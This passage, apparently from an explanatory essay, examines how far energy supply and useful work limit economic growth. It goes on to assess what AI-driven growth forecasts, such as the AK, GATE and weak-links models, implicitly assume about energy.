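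Even on a favourable reading, conversion efficiency need not account for most technical progress. Brockway and colleagues attribute a quarter of British growth since 1971 to producers' improvements in energy efficiency. That is a large contribution from a factor most growth models ignore, but other causes account for the remaining three quarters.

Furse draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same idea. The Solow residual has no upper limit, but conversion efficiency can't exceed 100 percent and in practice will stop well short of it. If technical progress consists mainly of better conversion, it must slow as engines and furnaces approach their limits. But the limit on efficiency restricts growth only to the extent that other kinds of progress can't take over. Furse also criticises Ayres and Warr for putting useful work into a conventional production function, because such functions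 often allow output with almost no energy, contrary to thermodynamics.

### The oil crises of the 1970s

Cause and effect would be easier to identify if something cut the energy supply for reasons unrelated to the economy. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 came close to doing this. By Kümmel and Lindenberger's figures, energy use then fell by up to 7 percent and output by up to about 3.5 percent. If the fall in energy use caused the whole fall in output, the elasticity was 3.5/7, or 0.5, similar to the one in Ayres and Warr's fits.

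But that condition is doubtful. Factories that close in a recession burn less fuel, so part of the fall in energy use resulted from the lost output. Higher oil prices also moved income from importing countries to exporters, and central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. Baqaee and Farhi's theory of large shocks also accounts for some of the lost output.

The American data in Warr and Ayres's 2006 paper don't show a break specific to the oil crises either. The clearest breaks in the relation between inputs and output came around 1916, 1931 and 1946, at the time of the First World War, the Great Depression and the end of the Second World War, none of which was an energy shortage. The results for the 1970s are mixed. One kind of test finds no significant break after the Second World War, while another finds breaks at 1970 and 1985, or at 1982, depending on the method used to choose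 the number of breaks.

In the US, though, useful work per unit of capital rose until 1973, when it reached 3.5 times its 1900 level, then fell to 2.5 times that level by the end of the century. The oil price rise is an obvious possible cause, but US oil production had peaked three years earlier, conversion efficiency had begun to improve more slowly, and services were growing faster than heavy industry. Whatever the cause, the economy kept growing for decades with less useful work per unit of capital.

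### Germany without Russian gas

In early 2022, Germany got about half its gas from Russia, and some industry leaders warned that losing it would wreck the economy. In March, Rüdiger Bachmann, Benjamin Moll, David Baqaee and colleagues predicted that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent. They reasoned that firms and households would find substitutes for much of the gas, and that the loss would depend mainly on how easily they could.

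Russia reduced its gas deliveries that summer and stopped pipeline gas to Germany around the start of September. German GDP grew between 1 and 2 percent in 2022 and shrank less than 1 percent in 2023. These figures don't measure the loss exactly, because nobody can observe what GDP would have been with Russian gas, but they fit the forecast far better than the warnings of collapse.

The comparison is imperfect. Bachmann and colleagues had considered a stop in the spring, but by September Germany had had months to fill its gas stores and find other suppliers. The winter was also mild, and the government subsidized energy bills. Some makers of fertilizer and other chemicals cut production, and their customers bought from abroad instead. This kept German output up but moved part of the energy use to other countries, which the world as a whole can't do.

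The German case is good evidence against strict short-run proportionality between gas and output, but much weaker evidence about long-run growth. Gas is one fuel among several, and people can get through a winter by burning more coal, lowering thermostats and running down stocks, none of which they can repeat every year on a larger scale. If output grew tenfold in 15 years while energy supply grew by 1.7 percent a year, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 87 percent, far more than anything seen in the German case.

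On the other hand, a sudden cut makes energy look more important than it would be over 15 years, because firms don't have time to redesign products or replace machines. A cut is also weak evidence of the effect of extra energy, which may be much smaller.

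## Measuring how far output can grow without more useful work

Output can grow faster than energy supply only if energy use per unit of GDP falls, as it has for decades. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) finds that the world uses about 30 percent less energy per unit of GDP than in 2000. Gresser (2025), in *The World is Growing More 'Carbon-Efficient'*, reports that world GDP grew 84 percent between 2005 and 2024, while primary energy use grew 33 percent. These figures imply that energy use per unit of GDP fell by about 1.7 percent a year.

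Energy intensity improved by about 2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 but only about 1.3 percent a year since, according to IEA figures reported by Power Technology. The IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) estimates an improvement of 1.8 percent for 2025, after about 1 percent in 2024, with over 3 percent in China and over 4 percent in India. Weather may explain some of the 2025 improvement, since the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) lists lower demand for cooling among the reasons energy use grew slowly that year. All of these rates are far below the 13 percent a year needed for the economy to grow tenfold in 15 years if energy supply kept growing at its present pace.

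Some rich countries have recently grown without using more energy. US consumption of delivered energy stayed roughly flat from 2010 to 2022 while GDP rose, according to *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026).

New technology can also raise energy intensity. In *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025) point to England and Wales, where GDP per kilowatt-hour fell from 21 cents to 11 when coal and steam arrived, so energy per unit of output nearly doubled. They warn that AI might have a similar effect at first, because companies are adopting it for profit before anyone has made it efficient. That is possible, but they also note that electrification and microelectronics caused no such fall.

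### Two ways to lower energy intensity

Energy intensity is the product of two ratios:

primary energy / GDP = (primary energy / useful work) × (useful work / GDP)

Suppose a country uses 100 units of primary energy for every million dollars of GDP and converts 10 percent of that energy into useful work. It could halve its energy intensity by raising conversion efficiency to 20 percent. Or it could keep the same machines and produce a million dollars of GDP with 5 units of useful work instead of 10. Physics limits how many times efficiency can double, but it sets no obvious ceiling on GDP per unit of useful work.

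Portugal is the best evidence for the view that only conversion efficiency has improved. *Structure and dynamics of useful work along the agriculture-industry-services transition* (Serrenho, Warr and colleagues, 2016) covers the country from 1856 to 2009. Brockway and colleagues report that over roughly that period, the share of delivered exergy that became useful work rose from 6 to 20 percent. Yet Portugal's useful work per unit of GDP is about the same now as in 1860, even though the country has moved from farming to industry to services.

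Other countries look different. The table shows how many times larger each quantity was at the end of the period than at the start. The figures for the three countries are based on estimates by Brockway and colleagues, and the world figures are based on their later database.

| Economy and period | Primary exergy | Conversion efficiency | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1971–2010 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
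| United Kingdom, 1971–2010 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| China, 1971–2010 | 3.96 | 2.46 | 9.76 |
| World, 1971–2020 | 2.32 | 1.38 | 3.20 |

US GDP roughly tripled between 1971 and 2010, so useful work per unit of GDP fell by about half. British GDP more than doubled, which implies a fall of more than a quarter. Useful work per unit of GDP has also fallen in China but risen in Mexico.

Worldwide, useful work grew by 2.4 percent a year and GDP by about 3 percent. Useful work per unit of GDP therefore fell by about 0.6 percent a year, or roughly a quarter over the period. Conversion efficiency improved at about the same rate, so each change accounts for about half of the fall in energy intensity.

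This is hard to reconcile with the usual summary of the research. In *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies selected from more than 11,000 references. They found that GDP often grows faster than material use or carbon emissions, but found no significant long-term decoupling of GDP from useful work. In their view, GDP can grow faster than primary energy use largely to the extent that primary energy is converted into useful work more efficiently.

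The length of the series partly explains this. In several countries, useful work per unit of GDP rose for much of the twentieth century and has fallen since about 1970. Over the whole period, the rise and fall can cancel out and leave no overall trend, even though the ratio has been falling for the past forty years. Several studies in the review report this reversal. Brockway and colleagues call the decline after 1970 modest, although their figures for the United States imply a large one. The review also had few studies of useful work to draw on, far fewer than of primary energy or emissions.

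Furse offers a different kind of evidence for a tight link, from a comparison of 101 countries. Differences in useful work per worker account for over 90 percent of the variation in GDP per worker, with both measured in logarithms. No country in the sample has high productivity and little useful work. But the gap between the poorest and richest countries is so large that, even with this high a correlation, one country could produce twice as much GDP per unit of useful work as another.

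In 2019, the six countries with the most GDP per unit of useful work were Hong Kong, Ireland, Singapore, Panama, Mauritius and Switzerland. Furse points out that all six are tax havens. When a company books its worldwide profits in Ireland, Irish GDP goes up without any increase in useful work there, so these countries are poor models for the rest of the world.

### Imported goods

A country can also lower its energy intensity by importing goods that take a lot of energy to make. Suppose its GDP is 100 and it uses 100 units of useful work, 20 of them in steelworks that contribute 2 to GDP. The steelworks close, the workers find office jobs that also contribute 2 but need only 1 unit of useful work, and the country imports its steel. Its useful work per unit of GDP falls by 19 percent, although the world still makes the same amount of steel.

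Haberl and colleagues describe a study by Moreau and colleagues that attributed most of the apparent decoupling in the European Union between 1990 and 2014 to outsourcing energy-intensive activities. Researchers can correct for this by counting the energy used anywhere in the world to make what a country consumes. Naqvi and Zwickl did so for 18 EU countries between 1995 and 2008 and still found some relative decoupling in almost every sector of the typical country. Trade therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the decoupling in Europe.

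Heavy industry also explains much of the difference between countries. Brockway and colleagues report that useful work per unit of GDP was statistically constant over time, and equal across 15 EU countries, once researchers allowed for household energy use and high-temperature industrial heat. A country with mild winters and no steelworks needs less useful work per unit of GDP, but some countries have to make the steel that others import.

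World totals don't have this problem, because the world as a whole has no imports. The worldwide fall of 0.6 percent a year in useful work per unit of GDP is therefore better evidence of real decoupling than the much larger fall in the United States. But it is slow enough that, after 15 years at that rate, the world would get only about 9 percent more GDP from each unit of useful work.

### When efficiency raises energy use

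Better engines and furnaces make useful work cheaper, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected energy savings that fails to appear:

rebound = 1 − (actual savings / expected savings)

If engineers expect a better furnace to save 10 units of fuel and it saves only 6, the rebound is 40 percent. A rebound above 100 percent means the improvement raises energy use.

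Most research on rebound covers households, which are easier to study than firms. Brockway and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate rebound for whole economies, using production functions with useful work as an input. The average estimate was 13 percent for the United States and the United Kingdom and 208 percent for China. At those rates, an efficiency improvement that should save 10 units of energy would save 8.7 units in the first two countries but raise energy use by 10.8 units in China.

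These numbers are very uncertain because the margins of error are wide and the results depend on the order in which the function combines its inputs. The method also relies on the cost-share theorem, which the same researchers doubt. A larger rebound in China is plausible, because China is still building its cities and factories and has many uses for cheaper useful work. Furse, citing this study and a 2021 one by Brockway and other co-authors, doubts that better efficiency reduces total energy use at all.

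Rebound makes efficiency less effective at cutting emissions, but it matters less when energy supply limits growth. If a country can get only 100 units of primary energy and raises its conversion efficiency from 16 to 20 percent, it gets 20 units of useful work instead of 16. People may want more energy, but they can't get it, and the extra 4 units of work are still available for production. Rebound does matter for predicting demand, because a forecaster who assumes that more efficient machines will reduce energy use by the full expected amount will probably underestimate how much energy people want.

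### How much more efficiency can add

The world converts 16 percent of its primary exergy into useful work. About 70 percent reaches customers, who turn about 23 percent of what they receive into useful work. Perfect efficiency at both stages would raise useful work from the same primary exergy only about sixfold, and Furse notes that each further gain tends to be harder and more expensive.

The room left to improve efficiency depends on how the energy is used. Brockway and colleagues estimate that devices for low-temperature heating and cooling are typically only 5 to 10 percent efficient, while industrial heating and transport are typically 30 to 40 percent efficient. Ordinary petrol and diesel road vehicles are less efficient than that, at 15 to 20 percent. Muscle work is about 6.5 percent efficient, and this has barely changed because human and animal bodies have barely changed.

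Heating has the most room for improvement. When it is 0°C outside, an ideal heat pump would keep a room at 20°C by delivering almost 15 units of heat (293/20) for each unit of electricity. A pump that delivers 4 units is therefore 27 percent efficient in exergy terms, compared with about 6 percent for a gas boiler. Low-temperature heat makes up little of the world's useful work, so replacing boilers adds little to the total directly, but it saves a lot of fuel. If space heating takes 20 of every 100 units of a country's energy, heat pumps running on solar or wind power could supply the same heat with about 5, which would free 15 units for other uses.

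How much more efficient an electric car is than a petrol car depends on where its electricity comes from. Suppose an electric car turns 80 percent of its electricity into motion. If a coal power station generates that electricity at 37 percent efficiency, the overall efficiency is about 30 percent, not quite double that of a petrol car. With solar power, which the IEA's convention counts as 100 percent efficient, the overall efficiency is 80 percent, more than four times that of a petrol car. Part of that advantage comes from the accounting convention, but the convention makes sense for estimating how much generating equipment people have to build.

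Average efficiency can stagnate even when individual machines improve, if energy use shifts towards less efficient tasks. This is called efficiency dilution. US conversion efficiency has stayed around 11 percent for half a century, according to Brockway and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2010, better devices alone would have raised useful work per unit of primary exergy by 29 percent, but the actual gain was 16 percent because Americans shifted towards less efficient uses such as air conditioning. China instead shifted towards heavy industry, which is relatively efficient in exergy terms. Furse argues that this is why China has overtaken the United States in average efficiency even though its individual processes are still less efficient.

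Electrification could raise efficiency faster, because solar and wind power avoid the losses of fossil power stations and electric motors waste less energy than engines. If 95 percent of primary exergy reached customers and they turned 40 percent of it into useful work, overall efficiency would be 38 percent, about 2.4 times the present level. These percentages are optimistic assumptions, not forecasts. To reach 38 percent in 15 years, efficiency would have to rise by about 6 percent a year, ten times as fast as it has since 1971. Brockway and colleagues expect more renewable electricity to reduce losses before energy reaches customers. They are less sure about the customers' own exergy efficiency, because electric cars would raise it and more air conditioning would lower it.

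### Growth on a fixed energy supply

Conversion efficiency has a ceiling, and waste heat eventually limits energy use. So in the very long run, GDP can keep growing only if people get ever more value from a fixed amount of useful work.

The physicist Tom Murphy thinks GDP can't keep growing indefinitely without more energy. If GDP grows while energy use and the price of energy stay the same, energy's share of GDP shrinks towards zero. If the share starts at 5 percent and GDP grows by 2 percent a year, the share falls to about 0.7 percent after a century. After about a thousand years, it is so small that, with today's population, one person on an average income could buy the world's entire energy supply. That is absurd, because everyone else would still need energy to eat and keep warm, and would bid up the price. Murphy concludes that energy's share of GDP can't fall below some minimum, and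 that growth must therefore stop.

Murphy's argument is a sound objection to the idea that energy could become almost free while remaining limited and essential. But a minimum energy share of GDP doesn't by itself stop growth. If energy's share stays at 5 percent while GDP doubles, spending on energy doubles too. If the amount of energy hasn't changed, its price has doubled relative to other things. GDP keeps growing as energy gets more expensive, as in the models of Solow and of Hassler and colleagues. To reach his conclusion, Murphy also has to assume that people can't keep getting more value from the same amount of energy.

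Economists usually reply, much as Stiglitz did to Daly, that value can grow through better quality and new goods. This shows that some growth needs no extra energy, but not that such growth can continue forever. People still need food, shelter and transport, and each requires a minimum amount of energy. If these make up a fixed part of energy use, then for output to keep growing without more energy, the rest of the economy has to produce ever more value from the remaining energy.

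Neither side can settle this with past data, because no economy has grown for centuries on a constant energy supply. For a 15-year forecast, how quickly output per unit of energy can rise matters more than whether it can rise forever.

### What real GDP measures

Both sides tend to talk about real GDP as if it were an amount of something. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that it isn't. Statisticians calculate its growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending:

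growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Real GDP doesn't behave like a quantity, because richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food. A higher real GDP isn't always better, and the total depends on the order in which new goods arrived as well as on what people consumed. Neither problem would arise if everyone had the same tastes and spent their money in the same proportions however rich they were.

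For example, suppose computing makes up 1 percent of spending, and people then use ten times as much of it while its price falls by 95 percent. Spending on computing halves, so its share falls to about 0.5 percent. Its weight is its average share, about 0.75 percent, so the tenfold increase raises real GDP by only about 1.7 percent (0.0075 × ln 10). Another tenfold increase with the same fall in price would add only about 0.9 percent. A huge increase in computing can therefore add little to real GDP, even if the extra computers use a lot of electricity.

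Trammell takes this further by imagining an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year. People have plenty of food and soon want more music, so quartets take up a growing share of spending, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Everyone has as much food as before and music as well, but real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet. If the quartets then disappeared, people would have only food again, yet GDP would be lower than if they had never had music.

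In another of Trammell's models, one good after another becomes free and unlimited, but people keep shifting their spending to newer, scarcer goods, and GDP growth never speeds up. He thinks something similar could happen with advanced AI. Robots might enormously increase what people can have without enormously increasing measured GDP.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagines the opposite case, an economy whose only product is horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles GDP, so GDP can rise without limit, but no number of horses would give people a life as good as a middle-class American's today. Feeding the horses would take an enormous amount of energy.

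This weakens Murphy's argument, because GDP can grow without more of anything physical. If statisticians count each year's goods as 2 percent better than last year's, real GDP can grow by 2 percent a year with constant energy use. But it also weakens the economists' reply, because if GDP can keep growing just because statisticians record better and newer goods, its growth doesn't show that people can have ever more of the things that take energy to make.

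It also affects the evidence on useful work. Portugal's ratio of useful work to GDP covers 150 years, from an economy of farms and mules to one of cars and phones, and the GDP figures depend on how spending shifted over that time. The ratio ended up where it started, but this may be partly a coincidence of how the index works. Comparisons over 10 or 15 years are safer because goods change less in that time, but they won't be safer if AI changes goods as quickly as some people expect.

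Trammell still thinks very fast GDP growth is possible. If robots can make everything, including more robots, he sees no obvious reason for growth to stay near its present rate. But he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, possibly natural resources, permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. He recommends tracking energy consumption directly to measure how fast people use up physical resources.

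The same GDP forecast can imply very different energy needs. If output grows tenfold because people build ten times as many houses, cars and roads, they will need several times as much useful work, even with much better methods. If most of the growth comes from better medicines, designs and software, they may need far less than that, depending on how much electricity computers use.

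## Finding what an AI growth forecast assumes about energy

Few forecasts of AI-driven growth mention energy, so a reader usually has to infer the assumption from the model behind the forecast. The table shows how widely current views differ. Its first three rows come from predictions that Moll and Imas collected but doubt. The scenarios come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by the AI company Anthropic. The last row comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger and colleagues (2026), who surveyed economists, AI company employees and three other groups.

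| View | Growth or level of GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | "Economic doublings" | 2030s |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | 30% a year or more | Coming decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–15% a year | Not given |
| Extreme scenario | 15% a year by 2030; GDP 32% higher than without AI | To 2030 |
| Substantial scenario | GDP 8.3% higher than without AI | To 2030 |
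| Modest scenario | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI | To 2030 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | Next 10–15 years |
| Survey median, all five groups | 2.5% a year | Around 2030 |

Not all of these are predictions. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Moll and Imas call their figure a reasonable baseline, but they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

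Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but in the words they quote, Douglas doesn't say how often the economy would double. Two doublings in a decade would be growth of about 15 percent a year, the top of Amodei's range. At 100 percent a year, the economy would double ten times in a decade and become about a thousand times larger.

### How the models produce fast growth

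In an ordinary growth model, a country can't get rich just by accumulating machines. With a fixed number of workers and a capital elasticity of 0.3, doubling the machines raises output by only 23 percent but doubles the wear, so eventually all of the country's savings go on replacing old machines.

Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, write the simplest case as

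Y = AK + BL

where A is the output of one unit of capital and B that of one worker. As machines multiply, the workers' part becomes negligible and leaves Y = AK. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

growth = sA − d

The amount of capital doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so growth no longer slows as machines accumulate. If technology also raises A, growth speeds up.

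Growth can still be slow, though. The US produces roughly 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. If investment is 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the formula gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. At the same investment rate, 30 percent growth would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.50 a year, even with no wear.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive explosive growth from cheap AI workers. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain costs about 15,000 dollars per worker, not counting robots. At that price, growth exceeds 30 percent if people invest at least a fifth of output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US industry data instead and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year.

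Y = AK has no term for energy, although the machines need it. Either K includes the energy supply, since power stations and solar panels are machines that other machines can build, or firms can buy as much energy as they want at a constant price. Erdil and Besiroglu's cost estimate makes the second assumption. They allow 30,000 dollars for three years of energy per chip, as much as the chip itself costs.

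That allowance is generous. Their example chip, Nvidia's H100, draws about 700 watts, or 18,400 kilowatt-hours over three years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 1,800 dollars. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled the bill, electricity prices could rise eightfold before AI workers cost more than Erdil and Besiroglu assumed. Expensive electricity is unlikely to invalidate their calculation, but a shortage could, because AI workers can't run without a power connection.

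If A is constant and the economy keeps the same mix of machines and products, ten times the output takes ten times the energy. The simplest model of very fast growth therefore includes no decoupling of energy use from output.

### When energy grows more slowly than machines

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that the AK model depends on a "knife-edge" condition. Capital's elasticity must be exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually set in.

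How much this matters depends on how much lower it is. Suppose energy is the one input that people can't expand:

Y = A × K^(1−e) × E^e

Here E is energy, K is capital, and e is the elasticity of output with respect to energy. If E is fixed, output per unit of capital falls in proportion to K^(−e) as capital grows. The table starts with capital growing by 30 percent a year and ignores depreciation. Technology is constant in the middle columns and improves by 1 percent a year in the last.

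| Energy's elasticity | Output when capital is 10 times larger | Output growth at that point | Long-run growth with better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.9 times | 25% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 4.5 times | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4.7% | 2% |

The last column uses a formula that Trammell and Korinek derive for land. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output growth g equals the rate of technical progress plus (1 − e)g. Solving for g gives the rate of technical progress divided by e. If energy supply grows by 1.7 percent a year instead of staying fixed, long-run growth is 1.7 percentage points higher in every row.

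Hammond's objection is correct but makes little difference for a long time if the elasticity is 0.05, close to energy's share of costs. If the elasticity is 0.4 to 0.5, as Ayres and Warr's fits imply, the objection is a serious problem for any forecast of sustained double-digit growth. The dispute about useful work therefore matters a great deal to these forecasts, although the fitted elasticities are unreliable for the reasons given earlier.

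The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is lower, a resource in fixed supply eventually holds back output, and its owners receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely in the foreseeable future. They point out that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and that human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the earth's surface. But today's income share is a poor guide to the effects of large changes, as Baqaee and Farhi's work on shocks shows, and the amount of sunlight doesn't determine how fast people can build solar panels.

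### Physical limits in the main models

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy drew wide attention to the possibility of very fast growth. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, Davidson argued that AI able to replace workers could bring back the accelerating growth of the centuries before 1900. He tentatively gave a 30 percent chance that, if sufficiently advanced AI arrived, world growth would exceed 30 percent a year at some point this century. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100.

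They also estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the earth. Trammell and Korinek's figure is five times higher, but if energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would reach the higher limit only six years after the lower one, in 32 years rather than 26.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that built-up land could expand about a hundredfold. So even if people never used energy or land more efficiently, output could grow a hundredfold, which takes less than 18 years at 30 percent a year. They judge it "unlikely" that these limits would prevent explosive growth.

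This argument is about how much room there is for growth. On how fast growth could be, they note that China sustained about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, so the world would only have to double China's best rate, and it would have AI to help. This evidence is weaker because China was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology and import their machines, which the world as a whole can't do.

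Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what happens when AI does research as well as other work. More output then funds more research, which raises output again. They calculate that this feedback makes growth accelerate if the elasticities of all the inputs that people can build up sum to more than 0.68. If energy were the only input that people couldn't build up, its elasticity would have to be below 0.32 for growth to accelerate. Energy's cost share is well below 0.32, but Kümmel and Lindenberger's estimates of its elasticity run from 0.35 to 0.73. Even with an elasticity that high, Erdil and Besiroglu expect that a rapid build-up of AI workers could cause explosive growth for a while.

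The research group Epoch AI built a computer model called *GATE* (2025). Users choose assumptions about chips, software and investment, and the model calculates how much work AI automates and how fast the economy grows. As AI makes labour something people can build, growth approaches the AK pattern, in which output rises in proportion to capital.

Energy can limit growth in *GATE* in two ways. The model has an optional input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources, which enters a Cobb-Douglas function much as energy did in the formula above. It also caps computing to limit waste heat. The cap is 2 × 10³⁸ calculations a year, which is what chips at the theoretical limit of efficiency could do with 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth.

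That cap is far too high to affect the next few decades. One percent of the earth's sunlight is roughly 80 times all the energy people use now. The cap is also set in calculations, not energy, and an H100 is nearly 3,000 times less efficient than the chips assumed in setting it. An economy running on H100s would need about 25 times all the earth's sunlight to reach the cap.

Epoch AI lists energy and electricity supply as future work, and expects that including them could substantially change its forecast of how soon and how widely people use AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a version of the model in which investors are uncertain and workers can't easily change jobs. After this work, the group thought explosive growth could occur in more scenarios than it had expected. It also warned that people who keep adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may be forcing the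 answer they want. That warning is fair, but electricity supply is a constraint that researchers can measure.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in the long run if computers can do all economically valuable work. Output becomes

Y = A × (Q + human labour measured in computing power) + a limited contribution from work left to people

where Q is the computing power available. Human labour is limited and Q is assumed to grow without bound, so output eventually grows at the same rate as Q. If AI also does research, output grows faster than Q, but only by a constant multiple.

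Restrepo supports the assumption about Q with estimates that the world's computers now do up to 10²¹ calculations a second and could eventually do 10⁵⁴, which is about 10²³ times the cap in *GATE*. The argument doesn't depend on so high a limit, since even the *GATE* cap would let computing grow about six billionfold.

Restrepo discusses energy in three short passages. For work that involves moving things, Q stands for a bundle of energy and computing power. Restrepo gives energy production as one example of "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo also expects AI to help increase the supply of energy and land.

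The bundle is convenient in a theory about the distant future, but it hides the main difficulty for a 15-year forecast. Better chips can do more calculations with the same electricity, so computing power can grow much faster than energy supply. But a robot lifting bricks still needs at least the energy that physics requires to lift them. If computing grows by 30 percent a year and energy by 2 percent, the growth of the bundle depends on how much of the economy's work is physical.

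Korinek and colleagues model the economy with only two inputs, labour and a single capital good. Investors supply more capital only if it earns a higher return. Chips, power stations and office blocks all count as the same good, so they could represent an electricity shortage only by making capital in general harder to expand. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, and largely for that reason end their scenarios in 2030.

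### The sceptics' reasons

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. Their objection is that the following would all have to happen within 10 to 15 years:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
- Customers buy the extra output and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
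- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

Only the second item involves energy directly. In it, Moll and Imas list "scarce physical inputs" alongside messy jobs and services people want from other people. If energy became scarce, people would have to spend more on it and less on what AI makes cheap.

Slow adoption of AI affects energy only by changing how soon it is needed. A tenfold rise in output over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, but over 40 years it requires only 5.9 percent, which leaves far more time to build power stations. The more likely slow adoption is, the less likely an energy shortage becomes, so a sceptic can't treat them as independent obstacles.

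The weak-links argument is more general. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2018, arguing that tasks AI can't do well could keep growth moderate even if AI automates nearly everything else. Charles Jones has since developed the idea, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a faulty rubber seal destroyed in 1986, however good its other parts were. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive.

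The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one group of inputs has a cost share v and stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/v)^(σ/(1−σ))

as long as σ is below one and technology doesn't change. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 for substitution between tasks. If software makes up 2 percent of costs, unlimited free software would then raise output by only about 2 percent, because the other 98 percent would hold it back.

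The same formula applies when energy is the input that limits output. If energy accounts for 5 percent of costs and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise at most 20-fold when σ is 0.5, 2.7-fold when it is 0.25 and 1.4-fold when it is 0.1. Hassler and colleagues found almost no substitution for fossil fuel from one year to the next. Stern and Kander estimated σ at about two thirds over two centuries of Swedish history, which would allow output to rise several hundredfold. The formula leaves out improvements in energy-saving technology, which would raise all these limits.

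Energy is in one respect a tighter limit than human work, because workers who lose their jobs to AI can move to other tasks but can add to the energy supply only indirectly, for example by helping to build power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that automating 90 percent of tasks could raise output a hundredfold when σ is 0.5. A factor of ten in that increase comes from workers moving into the remaining tasks.

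In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones himself emphasises human weak links, observing that computers calculate very fast but people still have to decide what to calculate. He expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimate that on individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. They attribute about half of past US growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

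Their projections vary a lot with the scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from their paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in their fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because they think automation will happen sooner. Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI can replace people, and more data on energy wouldn't settle it.

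Hammond also doubts that people would want so much output. A pizzeria that keeps getting more productive eventually runs out of people who want more pizza. Rich people still have only 24 hours in a day, and someone who owns dozens of cars can't drive them all. He expects profits would collapse if owners of capital spent their whole income on building more capital.

Erdil and Besiroglu's best reply is that most people are far from that point. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase GDP by orders of magnitude. But large houses, cars and frequent flights use a lot of energy, so demand as strong as this reply suggests would make energy supply a more serious problem. If Hammond is right, growth may slow before energy runs short.

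### Questions to ask about a forecast

1. When is the growth supposed to happen? Korinek and colleagues stop in 2030, so only power stations that people can finish within about four years matter for their scenarios. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds run to 2100, which leaves time to build an entirely new energy system.

2. Is the number a level or a growth rate? The extreme scenario has growth of 15 percent a year, but that pace comes only at the end. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, US GDP in that scenario is 44.4 trillion dollars in 2030, roughly 45 percent more than today. If growth stayed at 15 percent for 15 years, output would rise eightfold. The two versions need very different amounts of energy.

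3. How much of the extra output is physical? In the Anthropic model, AI directly affects only office and other knowledge work, which might suggest that growth needs little energy beyond that used by data centres. But the company expects faster design and permitting to lead to more construction, and construction needs steel and cement. A forecast with capable robots needs more energy still. Measured GDP is a poor guide to this mix, because it gives little weight to goods that have become cheap.

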